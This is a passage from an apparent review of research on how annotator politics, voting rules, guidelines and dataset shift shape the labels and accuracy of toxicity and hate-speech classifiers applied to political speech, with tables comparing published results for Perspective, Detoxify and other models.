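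The objection about strict individuals does not apply to Sap and colleagues' results, because their first survey counted each of the 641 people once and their second allowed for differences between annotators. The choice of texts better explains the conflict. Sap and colleagues picked posts about race and measured beliefs about race, while the larger datasets mix many kinds of comment, most of which have nothing to do with any given belief. An attitude that strongly affects how people label a few comments will hardly show in an average over all of them. Political speech often touches on beliefs that divide annotators, so the averages from mixed datasets probably understate how much annotators' politics affect the way they label it.

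*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) also found that labels varied with the labeller's politics, but the evidence is weak. In the study, 34 crowd workers labelled 1,000 posts from X about the 2024 US election. The further right the workers were, the more likely they were to label a post as hate speech. The correlation was about 0.14, or 2% of the variation. In the first survey by Sap and colleagues, conservatives were more lenient on anti-Black posts. The definition of hate speech may explain the difference, because here it included false statements that damage someone's reputation, so attacks on politicians could count. Chance may also explain it, since only six of the 34 workers called themselves conservative and only three were Republicans. Each worker labelled about 88 posts, and the test treated all of these labels as independent, so one or two strict conservatives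 could have produced the result.

### How a majority vote turns a pool into a rule

Suppose annotators come from two groups, and 70% of group A and 30% of group B would call a certain post harmful. If three quarters of the annotators come from group A, 60% of the pool would call the post harmful, compared with 40% if three quarters come from group B. The table shows how often a majority vote would label the post harmful for different numbers of annotators.

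| Annotators voting | Pool is three quarters group A | Pool is three quarters group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Larger panels make the label more consistent, but they make it depend almost entirely on who is in the pool. With 101 annotators, a panel from the first pool nearly always votes to ban the post and a panel from the second nearly always votes to allow it, even though 30% of one group and 70% of the other object to it in both pools. A classifier trained on such labels learns the majority's view as if it were a rule.

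Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues defend majority voting by citing a proof that labelling errors fall exponentially as the number of workers grows. This is a good argument when a text has one right answer and most workers can find it. But if workers disagree about what counts as harmful, extra votes only remove random errors, and the recruiter's choice of workers still determines which view wins the majority.

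Their own pool contained 14 Democrats, 16 independents, three Republicans and one socialist, and three workers labelled each post. If each worker was equally likely to see any post, Republicans would have cast at least two of the three votes on about 1.6% of posts, compared with 36% for Democrats. This may not have changed many labels, because the differences between political groups were small. But on a post where Republicans disagreed with everyone else, the Republican view would almost never have become the label.

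A minority of annotators can also be outvoted when the disagreement isn't political. In one dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution. If most annotators are men, a majority vote can remove that difference from the labels.

Outsiders usually cannot check whether a pool of annotators was politically balanced. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and similar material. At least 48 used a simple majority vote, and nine discarded texts on which annotators disagreed. The creators of 78 datasets reported nothing about who the annotators were, and only three datasets came with information about annotators' politics. Some imbalances are deliberate, as in the datasets Sap and colleagues mention whose creators chose crowd workers for their liberal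 views.

Training on the fraction of annotators who objected, as Wulczyn and colleagues did, reduces the problem. One pool would give the post in the example a label of 0.6 and the other would give it 0.4, instead of opposite verdicts. But the pools still differ, and it is still unclear whose objections the score predicts. An operator who used a threshold of 0.5 would also turn the two values back into opposite verdicts.

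### What a written guideline settles

Whether annotators should label by their own opinions depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to collect labels. In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own views, as in a survey, and researchers treat disagreement as information. In the prescriptive approach, annotators all apply the same written guideline, and disagreement suggests that an annotator has made a mistake or that the guideline is unclear. A researcher who studies public opinion needs descriptive labels, and a platform that enforces a policy needs prescriptive ones.

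Röttger and colleagues tested how instructions affect agreement between annotators. They divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave all of them the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 for the detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the short definition.

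Detailed guidelines clearly improve agreement between annotators, but the result for the short definition matters more for existing datasets, because many annotators get little else. Annotators with only a short definition appear to fall back on their own opinions, which leaves the developer with labels that neither follow a fixed rule nor represent public opinion. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues gave their workers a one-sentence definition of hate speech, and agreement was similarly low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18.

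High agreement shows only that annotators are consistent, since two teams with opposite guidelines could each agree perfectly among themselves. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that someone must choose which belief the guideline enforces, and that the choice may leave out minorities who had no part in writing it. Strict guidelines thus move the decision from the annotators to whoever writes the guideline. For political speech, the writer has to decide whether parties count as protected groups, how much abuse a politician should tolerate and whether a false accusation is a form of hate.

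Using a written guideline is still an improvement in one respect, because people can read it, object to it and compare it with other policies much more easily than they could with the unstated views of a few dozen crowd workers. For example, a news site could reject a classifier whose guideline protects party supporters if the site's own rules do not.

Annotators' opinions also influence labels when the guidelines don't cover a case. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidance in 2021. They also cite earlier research which found that targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels but did not eliminate it. Guidelines will not cover new political slogans at first, and if all the annotators share a political outlook, they may fill such gaps in the same way,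 so that agreement stays high. Casas and Williams (2022), in *Labeler Characteristics Bias*, observe that researchers usually measure agreement and use the labels if it is satisfactory. That check cannot reveal a bias that the annotators share.

The question that annotators answer must also match the way the classifier will be used. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people label things differently when asked a factual question, such as whether a text has a certain feature, than when asked whether the text breaks a rule. According to MIT's news report on the study, models trained on factual labels often judge rule violations more harshly than people do. (The report calls these labels "descriptive", but Röttger and colleagues use that term in a different sense.) A developer who asks annotators only whether posts are insulting, then uses the labels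 to remove posts, may get a classifier stricter than the annotators.

Even when labelling guidelines match a classifier's use well, the match may not last. Wang, Caines and Hutchings point out that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic speech, so labels that followed the old policies may now be wrong.

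## Classifier scores checked against human judgements of political text

Researchers can test a harm classifier on political text by comparing its scores with the labels people give to a sample of that text. Published results vary widely, even for a single classifier. Perspective API reached an F1 of 0.92 on TikTok videos about an election, but no more than 0.33 on tweets by members of Congress. Some of this variation comes from the human labels, which depend on who gives them and under what instructions.

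### Television news

*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested Perspective on three American programmes: Sean Hannity's show on Fox News, Rachel Maddow's on MSNBC, and PBS NewsHour. The 51 transcripts came from 17 days in February 2019 when all three shows aired. A research assistant marked speaker turns that seemed notably civil or uncivil. Other assistants then rated 219 snippets of about 200 words, most of them containing one of those turns, on four ten-point scales such as polite to rude and calm to agitated. Two people rated each snippet, and their ratings agreed well, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.86.

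| | Hannity | Maddow | NewsHour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncivil turns per episode, marked by a person | 4.53 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| Turns per episode that Perspective scored 0.5 or higher | 6.18 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| Average human rating of snippets (10 is least civil) | 7.09 | 4.97 | 3.87 |
| Average Perspective score of snippets | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Perspective ranked Hannity's show where human raters did but reversed the order of the other two. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.51 for snippets and 0.29 for whole transcripts, accounting for about 26% and 8% of the variation in ratings. The 0.51 probably overstates the agreement, because nearly half the snippets came from around a notably uncivil turn, and extreme cases are easier to tell apart than ordinary ones.

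Perspective missed sarcasm almost completely. When the president proposed fireworks for the Fourth of July, Maddow predicted that he would next claim to have invented baseball and rap music. The raters gave this passage 7.63 out of 10 for incivility, but Perspective gave it 0.10 out of 1. Hannity's incivility was more like the kind found in online quarrels. A passage in which he called journalists "psychos" and "too stupid to listen" got 8.13 from the raters and 0.80 from Perspective.

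On NewsHour the errors were in the opposite direction, because the programme reports on violence and its guests sometimes use strong words about their own lives. One guest, a teacher at a school where there had been a shooting, called arming teachers the "stupidest" idea she had ever heard.

To find out which words raised the scores, Hede and colleagues took 2,671 words from the transcripts and put each one into five neutral sentences, such as "They whispered ___ to themselves." They set aside 65 words they considered offensive. About 50 of the others raised the score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or higher, including "Muslim", "gay", "women", "killed" and "shooting". Jigsaw had already changed Perspective to stop identity words from having this effect. Another 325 words raised the scores by a smaller but still unusual amount, among them "Democrats", "Republicans", "Trump", "Obama" and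 "voters".

A small increase in scores could affect a comparison between programs, though it hardly matters to a moderator who looks only at scores above 0.8. The average snippet scores of NewsHour and Maddow's show differed by only 0.02, and 196 NewsHour segments contained one of the 50 or so strong trigger words, compared with 55 of Maddow's. The word test does not show how much of the error these words caused, since one word has more influence in a six-word sentence than in a 200-word passage.

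The length of the snippets may also have caused errors. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. If the limit already applied in 2021, Perspective scored less than half of a typical snippet.

### Tweets by members of Congress

In *Incivility or Invalidity?* (2025), Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin tested Perspective on tweets by members of Congress. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the study compared Perspective's scores with human labels for political incivility at every possible threshold, and the best F1 score was 0.33. A classifier would get that score if, for example, it found half of the uncivil tweets and only a quarter of the tweets it flagged were uncivil.

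No threshold gave Perspective's scores an F1 above 0.33, and how bad that is depends on how rare incivility was in the sample. A threshold of zero flags every tweet, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the uncivil share, p, so F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p). Since that F1 can't have exceeded 0.33, p was at most about 20%. If p was close to 20%, the scores were nearly useless, because flagging every tweet would have given about the same F1. If p was 5%, flagging every tweet would have given an F1 of only 0.10, so the scores did contain information, though they would still have been a poor basis for calling any particular tweet uncivil.

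Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) had already drawn conclusions from scores like these in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*. They applied a classifier to all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009 and found that incivility rose by 23% over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues cite this as a case of researchers using Perspective's toxicity score to measure political incivility without acknowledging that the two differ. A low F1 for single tweets does not by itself refute a trend across a million of them, and the same is true of comparisons between parties and platforms.

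### A random day on Twitter

HateDay covers a wider range of speech than news programmes and congressional accounts. Tonneau and colleagues drew random samples from the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours starting on 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all. Three annotators practised until their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) reached 0.7, then labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under detailed guidelines. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets are plainly harmless and therefore easy to agree on.

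The HateDay researchers tested Perspective's identity-attack score, which fits their definition of hate speech better than its toxicity score does. They also tested open hate-speech models that were popular in August 2024 and two small general language models from that year, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. For comparison, they ran the same classifiers on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of short sentences that one of them, Paul Röttger, had earlier written with others to test known difficulties such as negation. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

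These figures exaggerate the loss of skill, because average precision falls as hate becomes rarer even if error rates stay the same. Random guessing would score about 0.7% on HateDay, so 9.4% is about 13 times the chance score. That score is still far too low for automatic removal. The best model did not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any of the 12 samples.

Perspective was usually the best classifier, but its results varied widely. Its average precision on French tweets was 37.7%, almost as high as on French academic datasets. On American tweets it was 12.3%, compared with 58.9% on the corresponding academic datasets. The two general language models scored below 5% on the American tweets. Both are tiny by 2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's leading models would perform.

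Among the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, an average of 32% were false alarms that were offensive but not hateful. Other high-scoring tweets quoted hateful remarks to question them, or were replies that nobody could judge without the earlier conversation.

Political groups were among the most common targets of hate in HateDay, along with racial and gender groups. Their share of hateful tweets was highest in the German sample, at 66%. In two thirds of the samples, political hate made up a much larger share of hate than it does in research datasets. It was also more likely than other hate to escape detection. Tonneau and colleagues found that political hate was over-represented among hateful tweets outside the top 1% of classifier scores in 10 of the 12 samples, while religious hate was under-represented in 10.

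Some of these misses may occur because HateDay counts political groups as targets of hate speech and many training datasets do not. A classifier trained on the narrower definition would not flag "Greens are vermin" even if its training data included thousands of similar insults.

To see whether training data mattered, the researchers compared each target of hate's share of academic datasets with its share of the hateful tweets in each Twitter sample. The similarity between the two sets of shares correlated at 0.76 with the best classifier's average precision. The amount of labelled data in a language had no significant correlation with performance (−0.47, p = 0.127).

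This is suggestive evidence that developers need more relevant labels, not just more labels. But it rests on only 12 samples, some of which share training datasets. Differences in how common hate was may also explain part of the correlation. India had one of the better matches between datasets and real targets, and Perspective reached 42.9% there, but 1.7% of Indian tweets were hateful, compared with 0.5% of American ones. Higher prevalence would raise average precision even if the training data were equally relevant. The estimates are also rough, since the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

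With classifiers this weak, catching most hate takes a lot of human review. Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much hate moderators would catch by reviewing the highest-scoring tweets and removing the hateful ones. Reviewing 1% of all tweets would catch 20% to 40% of hate in most samples. To catch more than 80%, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, and in Turkish, reviewing 10% would catch only 40%. Ten per cent of a day's tweets came to 19,300 for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. If each moderator spent ten seconds per tweet and read for seven hours a day, reviewing the English tweets alone would take about 2,000 moderators every day.

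Hateful tweets quickly become rarer as moderators read down the classifier's ranking. Of 100,000 tweets at the average rate of hate, 700 are hateful. Moderators who read the 1,000 highest-scoring tweets would find roughly 210 of them, or about one in every five tweets. Reading the next 9,000 would turn up about 350 more, or one in 26. This is still much better than reading tweets at random, where about one in 140 is hateful. Platforms also have better information than the researchers did, including user reports, posting histories and private classifiers, so their moderators may need to read fewer tweets to find the same amount of hate.

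### Political posts on which classifiers did well

Rao, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Polarized Online Discourse on Abortion*, studied 3.5 million tweets from the year the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. To check their classifiers, they had graduate coders label a random 300 of these tweets. Three coders read each tweet, using definitions of each kind of hostility, and the majority decided its label.

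| What coders looked for | Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Obscenity | Detoxify | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Toxicity | Detoxify | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Insults | Detoxify | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Hate speech | RoBERTa model trained on hate speech | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Detoxify's F1 of 0.90 for toxicity is a good result, given how divisive abortion is and that the tweets were posted several years after the news comments in its training data. But Detoxify missed four insults in ten, and nearly half of the tweets that the hate-speech model flagged were not hateful. The hate-speech model was trained mainly on hate against women and immigrants, which covers only part of what people on either side of the abortion debate say about each other.

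Perspective has also done fairly well on Reddit. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick, 2021) cites an earlier study of toxicity in political subreddits, *Quick, Community-Specific Learning* (Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak, 2020), as evidence that Perspective's judgements of such comments are, on average, comparable to a single person's. That is impressive for a classifier that scores each comment without the surrounding conversation, but one person is a modest standard because annotators often disagree about toxicity. An average can also hide serious errors on particular kinds of comment, such as quotations or sarcasm.

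The best result comes from TikTok. In *Manual validation of toxicity detection*, Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025) took 100 random videos from their collection on the 2024 US election. Two annotators labelled the transcripts as toxic or non-toxic, agreed well (kappa 0.79) and settled their differences by discussion. Against these labels, Perspective's precision, recall and F1 were all 0.92.

The researchers used the median score in their whole collection as the threshold, so Perspective labelled about half the videos toxic. Since precision and recall were equal, the annotators must have found about half of them toxic too. The test therefore shows that Perspective can separate the more toxic half of election videos from the less toxic half. The researchers needed only this, because their analysis used the scores themselves and no threshold. Finding the worst 1% of videos, as a platform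 might want to do, would be much harder.

### Why the results differ so much

The table below lists the main tests. Their results are not on one scale, so the useful comparison is between the conditions.

| Test | Text | What people judged | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | TikTok transcripts, 2024 election | Toxicity | Perspective | F1 0.92 |
| Rao and colleagues | Tweets on abortion, 2022 | Toxicity | Detoxify | F1 0.90 |
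| Rao and colleagues | Tweets on abortion, 2022 | Hate speech | RoBERTa model | F1 0.66 |
| Hede and colleagues | Television news, 2019 | Incivility | Perspective | Correlation 0.51 |
| Gervais, Dye and Chin | Tweets by members of Congress | Political incivility | Perspective | Best F1 0.33 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Random tweets, 2022 | Hate speech, including political hate | Perspective and others | Average precision 9.4% |

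Classifiers did best when people judged the same thing the classifier had learned to score. In both tests with an F1 of 0.90 or more, people judged toxicity and the classifier was a toxicity model. The abortion study gives the clearest evidence because the same coders judged the same tweets for different kinds of harm. F1 ranged from 0.95 for obscenity, which depends largely on vocabulary, to 0.66 for hate speech, which requires a judgement about whom a tweet attacks and why.

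Agreement between classifier scores and human judgements also depends on genre. Ordinary users arguing about abortion swear and call each other names, much like the commenters whose posts were used to train Detoxify and Perspective. Politicians and television hosts have reasons to avoid swearing, so more of their hostility takes the form of accusation, ridicule or sarcasm. In the television study, Perspective's scores rose with human ratings mainly for Hannity, who used plain insults.

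Finally, harm was common in some samples and rare in others, which changes F1 even when error rates stay the same. Suppose Perspective made errors on congressional tweets at the same rates as on TikTok videos, finding 92% of uncivil tweets and wrongly flagging 8% of civil ones. If 10% of the tweets were uncivil, precision would be 56% and F1 about 0.70. F1 would fall to 0.33 only if about 2% of the tweets were uncivil. Unless uncivil tweets were that rare, Perspective must have made errors at higher rates on the tweets, or people must have been judging something other than toxicity.

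### Comparing groups instead of judging posts

A classifier that is wrong about most of the posts it flags can still rank groups correctly. The share of a group's posts that it flags is:

recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the group's posts that are uncivil. Suppose 4% of party A's posts and 2% of party B's are uncivil, and the classifier has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5% for both parties. It flags 6.8% of A's posts and 5.9% of B's. Only 29% of the flags on A's posts are correct, and only 17% of those on B's. But over many thousands of posts the random errors almost cancel out, so the classifier ranks A above B nearly every time. It still understates the gap, since A's share of uncivil posts is twice B's but its share of flagged posts is only 15% higher.

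If party B talks more about war and crime, and this raises the false-positive rate on its posts to 7%, the classifier flags 7.9% of B's posts and the ranking reverses. A larger sample would not help, because the extra errors all raise B's rate. Something like this probably happened to NewsHour, whose reports on violence and identity moved it above Maddow's show.

The abortion study may have a similar problem. Rao and colleagues concluded that conservatives posted more hate speech than liberals. Their hate-speech model was trained mostly on attacks on women and immigrants, so it may recognise hostility toward these groups more readily than toward, say, religious believers. If conservatives and liberals tend to attack different groups, the model could rate one side as more hateful even if both were equally hateful.

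Comparisons are safer when the groups write about similar things. Rajadesingan and colleagues asked whether Americans are more hostile to political opponents in subreddits about politics than in subreddits about other topics. They used the fifth version of Perspective and added up its scores as if they were probabilities, with no threshold. On this measure, 29.8% of replies to opponents were toxic in political subreddits and 24.4% in the others. The same difference appeared among replies that weren't about politics, so it is less likely that political names and topics caused it by raising the scores. The percentages themselves are probably too high, because Jigsaw scaled the scores on a sample that was half toxic.

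In the same paper, Rajadesingan and colleagues trained another classifier to identify comments about politics and checked it against human labels for 10,000 comments. Among comments it scored between 0.5 and 0.6, people labelled 47.5% of those from political subreddits as political, but only 18.9% of those from other subreddits. Because the same score meant different things in the two types of community, the researchers converted scores into probabilities separately for each. They did not do this for toxicity scores, where the same problem could arise.

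A measured trend is also reliable only if the classifier's error rate stays stable over time. The 23% rise that Frimer and colleagues found could be accurate or even too low. It could also be partly due to members of Congress tweeting more about shootings, abortion or racism in later years. Researchers would need human labels for both early and late tweets to separate these explanations.

Scores can also provide some information about individual people when each has written many posts. Hopp, Vargo and colleagues (2020), in *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility*, asked people how often they were uncivil in online political discussion. Those who admitted to more incivility tended to post text that Perspective marked as uncivil. Self-reports are imperfect, but they aren't skewed by particular words as Perspective's scores are, so the agreement is useful evidence. Two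 of the four researchers, Lucas Dixon and Nithum Thain, had worked on the Wikipedia project that Perspective grew out of.

Researchers were still using Perspective to compare groups in its final year. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used it to score posts and replies on X about the 2024 US election, to find out whether partisans are toxic in general or mainly toward the other side. Staying within one platform and one campaign removes many differences in subject, but replies to opponents could still look a little more toxic than they are. This would happen if people name the opposing party more often when they address its supporters, and if party names still raise scores slightly, as they did in 2021.

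### Tests on datasets the classifier has not seen

Researchers measure how well a classifier transfers by training it on one dataset and testing it on another. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, did this with a toxicity model that they built to study 89.6 million tweets by politically engaged Americans. They trained it on Civil Comments and on millions of copies of those comments in which they replaced words with misspellings that people use online. They reported that it outperformed Perspective, but they compared the two on other Civil Comments and a separate collection of 107,620 social-media comments, not on the political tweets. The table shows F1, averaged over toxic and harmless comments.

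| Classifier | Civil Comments | Other social-media comments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hanley and Durumeric's model | 0.852 | 0.540 |
| Perspective | 0.842 | 0.410 |
| Detoxify (unbiased model) | 0.812 | 0.432 |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 version | 0.579 | 0.591 |

The three toxicity models all did much worse on the second collection than on Civil Comments. GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, had no special training for the task and did about equally well on both. It was the worst of the four models on Civil Comments and the best on the second collection. This fits the idea that the trained models had learned the habits of one group of annotators as well as a more general notion of toxicity.

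The new model's higher F1 on the second collection overstates its advantage over Perspective, because F1 depends on the threshold, which was 0.5 for both. The new model's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.415 and Perspective's at 0.417, so the two were equally good at ordering the comments. GPT-4o's correlation was higher, at 0.617, but Hanley and Durumeric chose their own model for the tweets because running GPT-4o on 89.6 million of them would have taken too much time and money.

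Newer tests have found similar results in other settings. In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, Gajewska (2026) trained two language models, BERT and HerBERT, on posts from a Polish social network, some of which its moderators had removed as harmful. She tested them on Facebook comments about a controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a well-known influencer. BERT's F1 fell from 0.875 to 0.568, and HerBERT's from 0.830 to 0.507. About half of the Facebook comments were misogynistic or stereotyping, so HerBERT did little better than random guessing.

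When Gajewska trained the same two models on 693 of the Facebook comments, F1 on the rest rose to about 0.75 for BERT and 0.76 for HerBERT. A few hundred relevant labels recovered much of the loss, as the theory of shifting domains would suggest. She also tested two Polish guard models without further training. Their scores fell on the Facebook comments, from 0.749 to 0.686 for HerBERT-Guard and from 0.875 to 0.632 for Bielik-Guard. Both still did better on these comments than the models trained on general harmful posts, perhaps because the guard models' training covered more kinds of harm.

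The exact figures are uncertain because each test on the Facebook comments used only 174, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Most of the labels also came from two language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, with an expert deciding where they disagreed. When an expert independently labelled 100 comments, GPT-5.5 matched 79 of the expert's labels and Grok 4.3 matched 73. The drops for BERT and HerBERT are much too large for sampling error to explain, but a difference of five points between two guard models could easily be chance.

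Girón and colleagues tested a way to make hate speech classifiers transfer more easily to new datasets. They asked a language model ten narrow yes-or-no questions about each text, rather than whether it was hate speech. The questions included whether the text targets a protected group, whether it dehumanises anyone, and whether the speaker endorses the words or only quotes them. A decision tree, a simple chain of rules, then learned from a labelled dataset which combinations of answers count as hate. The researchers trained the trees on one dataset and tested them on others, using language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also trained conventional classifiers directly on the labels.

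The directly trained classifiers generally did better on new texts from the same dataset, but the checklist's performance dropped less when the dataset changed. With some models and training sets, the checklist also outperformed the classifiers on unfamiliar data. A likely reason is that the ten questions mean the same thing across datasets, even when the definition of hate differs. The decision tree still learns the definition used in its training dataset. If the tree requires the target to be a protected group, it will not flag an attack on a party's voters unless the question counts political affiliation as protected.

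## Nine classifiers and three political groups judging the same news comments

Testing a classifier against human labels makes sense only if the labels can reasonably be treated as correct, and people often disagree about political speech. A noise audit avoids this problem because it needs no correct answers. Several judges assess the same cases, and the audit measures how much they disagree. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Olivier Sibony defined noise as unwanted variability in professional judgements, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described bias as the average error. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which, but a noise audit will not detect a mistake that both doctors make.

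Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, used this method on American political discussion. They ran nine classifiers, each trained on a different dataset of offensive speech, on three million comments sampled from more than 92 million on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, posted between 2014 and 2022. They also asked Democrats, Republicans and Independents to rate 2,338 of the comments. The classifiers are older than today's guard models, so the results are weak evidence about the newer models.

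### How much the classifiers disagreed

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two judges and is based on how often a random pair of them agrees. The nine classifiers scored between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the network.

A kappa of 0.25 is low. If the classifiers flag 10% of comments on average, then when one flags a comment, the chance that another does too is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90, or about a third.

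The nine classifiers unanimously flagged only 0.03% of the comments, about 900 out of three million. This figure alone is weak evidence of widespread disagreement, because one classifier that hardly ever flags anything would make unanimous flags rare even if the other eight always agreed. It is more worrying that about 17.5% of the comments, some 525,000, were flagged by only one classifier. A platform that removed whatever its classifier flagged would keep or delete each of these comments depending on which of the nine it used.

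If each comment has one right answer, disagreement between classifiers implies a minimum error rate. When exactly one of nine classifiers flags a comment, either that classifier is wrong or the other eight are, so at least one in nine verdicts on such comments is wrong.

The training datasets defined harm in different ways, and Weerasooriya and colleagues merged their labels into "offensive" and "not offensive" to compare the classifiers. Some of the disagreement is therefore not noise in Sibony's sense.

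Other disagreements can't be justified this way. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) examined toxicity models whose classifications vary with trivial training choices, such as the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). The audit's kappa combines both kinds of disagreement, so we can't tell from it how much of each there was.

### What the political groups found offensive

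Weerasooriya and colleagues chose some of the 2,338 rated comments because the classifiers disagreed about them, so the comments were not a random sample. According to the dataset card for VOICED, the published collection of ratings, half the comments are on general topics, a quarter are about abortion and a quarter about guns. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) report in *ARTICLE* that there were 726 raters, of whom 34% were Democrats, 36% Republicans and 30% Independents.

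Agreement between political groups was moderate at best, with a maximum kappa of 0.43, but every pair of groups agreed with each other more than any group agreed with any classifier. People and classifiers agreed even less on comments about abortion and guns.

Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other more than the classifiers agreed with either group, but this gap alone is weak evidence that the parties understand each other's standards better than the classifiers capture them. Two features of the study would have widened it. One is the choice of comments. If four of the nine classifiers flag a comment and five do not, at least four will differ from any human rating. Selecting such comments lowers agreement between people and classifiers without necessarily lowering agreement among people.

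The other is the cut-off for offence. Raters answered on a scale, and the researchers counted every answer above "not at all offensive" as offensive, so mild distaste had the same weight as outrage. Suppose people call 60% of comments offensive by this standard, and a classifier flags only the worst 20%. Even if people find every flagged comment offensive, they and the classifier agree on 60% of comments, and chance agreement is 44%. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44), or 0.29, although the classifier has made no false alarms and may rank the comments perfectly. The political groups all used the same scale and cut-off, so this problem was less likely to affect agreement between them.

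Agreement between individuals was much lower than agreement between groups. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalysed VOICED and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18 among Democrats, 0.14 among Republicans and 0.21 among Independents. On a comparable measure, Republicans agreed with everyone else at 0.15, slightly more than they agreed with one another. Knowing a rater's party therefore helps very little in predicting a single rating. Individual differences partly cancel out in a majority vote, which is how agreement between the groups could reach 0.43.

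Careless raters may account for some of this disagreement. When Pandita and colleagues removed the 25 raters who agreed least with others, about 3% of the total, alpha rose to 0.24 among Democrats, 0.17 among Republicans and 0.25 among Independents. But removing the raters who agree least will raise agreement whether or not they were careless.

Dutta and colleagues tried to identify careless raters without penalising unusual opinions. They showed Mistral-7B, a small language model, ten of each rater's ratings and had it predict the rest. They treated a rater as inconsistent if the predictions had an F1 score below 0.45. About 55% of VOICED's raters passed, compared with 70% in a larger dataset of social-media comments.

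One example suggests that the test is too harsh. A rater saw two comments opposing government control of abortion and labelled only one offensive. Dutta and colleagues regard this as a contradiction. But the comment labelled offensive also called the "rioting" ridiculous, while the other insulted the religious right. A committed supporter of abortion rights could sincerely give both answers. Some raters who failed the test may have had clear political views that a small model could not infer from ten examples.

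### Two comments about politics

Pandita and colleagues discuss a comment from CNN's channel in which the writer swears at abortion, calls it murder and asks what is wrong with its supporters. Among the raters, 66% of Democrats, 77% of Republicans and 100% of Independents found it offensive. A classifier that relies on profanity would flag this comment and match the majority of every group. But it would probably also flag a supporter of abortion rights who used the same swear word, and would not flag the murder accusation if the writer phrased it politely. The match doesn't show whether the raters objected to the swearing, the accusation or both.

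A comment from MSNBC's channel reads "Send trump and his deranged softy sons to Iran!!!" It contains no swear words or slurs, so the same classifier would miss it. Yet 83% of Democrats, 83% of Republicans and 87% of Independents called it offensive. Recognising the hostility requires knowing that sending an American president's family to Iran would put them in danger.

A comment that ended "Fricking Dems" offended 66% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans and all of the Independents, so people were not simply defending their own side. But each group had only a handful of raters, and one or two people could have produced these differences.

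### Predicting what other people would find offensive

Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked raters to predict how members of the other political groups would judge each comment, and they call these predictions vicarious offence. If the predictions were accurate, a developer with few Republican raters could ask Democrats and Independents to predict Republicans' judgements instead.

Democrats and Independents largely agreed about what Republicans would find offensive, but they were often wrong. A developer who checked labels by measuring agreement, and had no Republican raters, might reasonably take this as confirmation because the two groups have different politics. The developer would need Republicans' own ratings to discover the mistake.

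The groups may have shared a stereotype. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) describes survey research in which American partisans overestimated how extreme the other party's views of them were. People with the same exaggerated idea of Republicans would make the same wrong predictions, and adding more of them would increase agreement without improving accuracy.

The figures from Pandita and colleagues let readers check whether predicting helped at all. Their measure works like Krippendorff's alpha but compares people in different groups. The table shows how well each group's own ratings matched outsiders' personal opinions, and how well they matched outsiders' predictions.

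| Group that rated the comments | Match with outsiders' own opinions | Match with outsiders' predictions |
|---|---:|---|
| Democrats | 0.148 | 0.140 (Republicans), 0.183 (Independents) |
| Republicans | 0.154 | 0.127 (Democrats), 0.163 (Independents) |
| Independents | 0.178 | 0.145 (Democrats), 0.171 (Republicans) |

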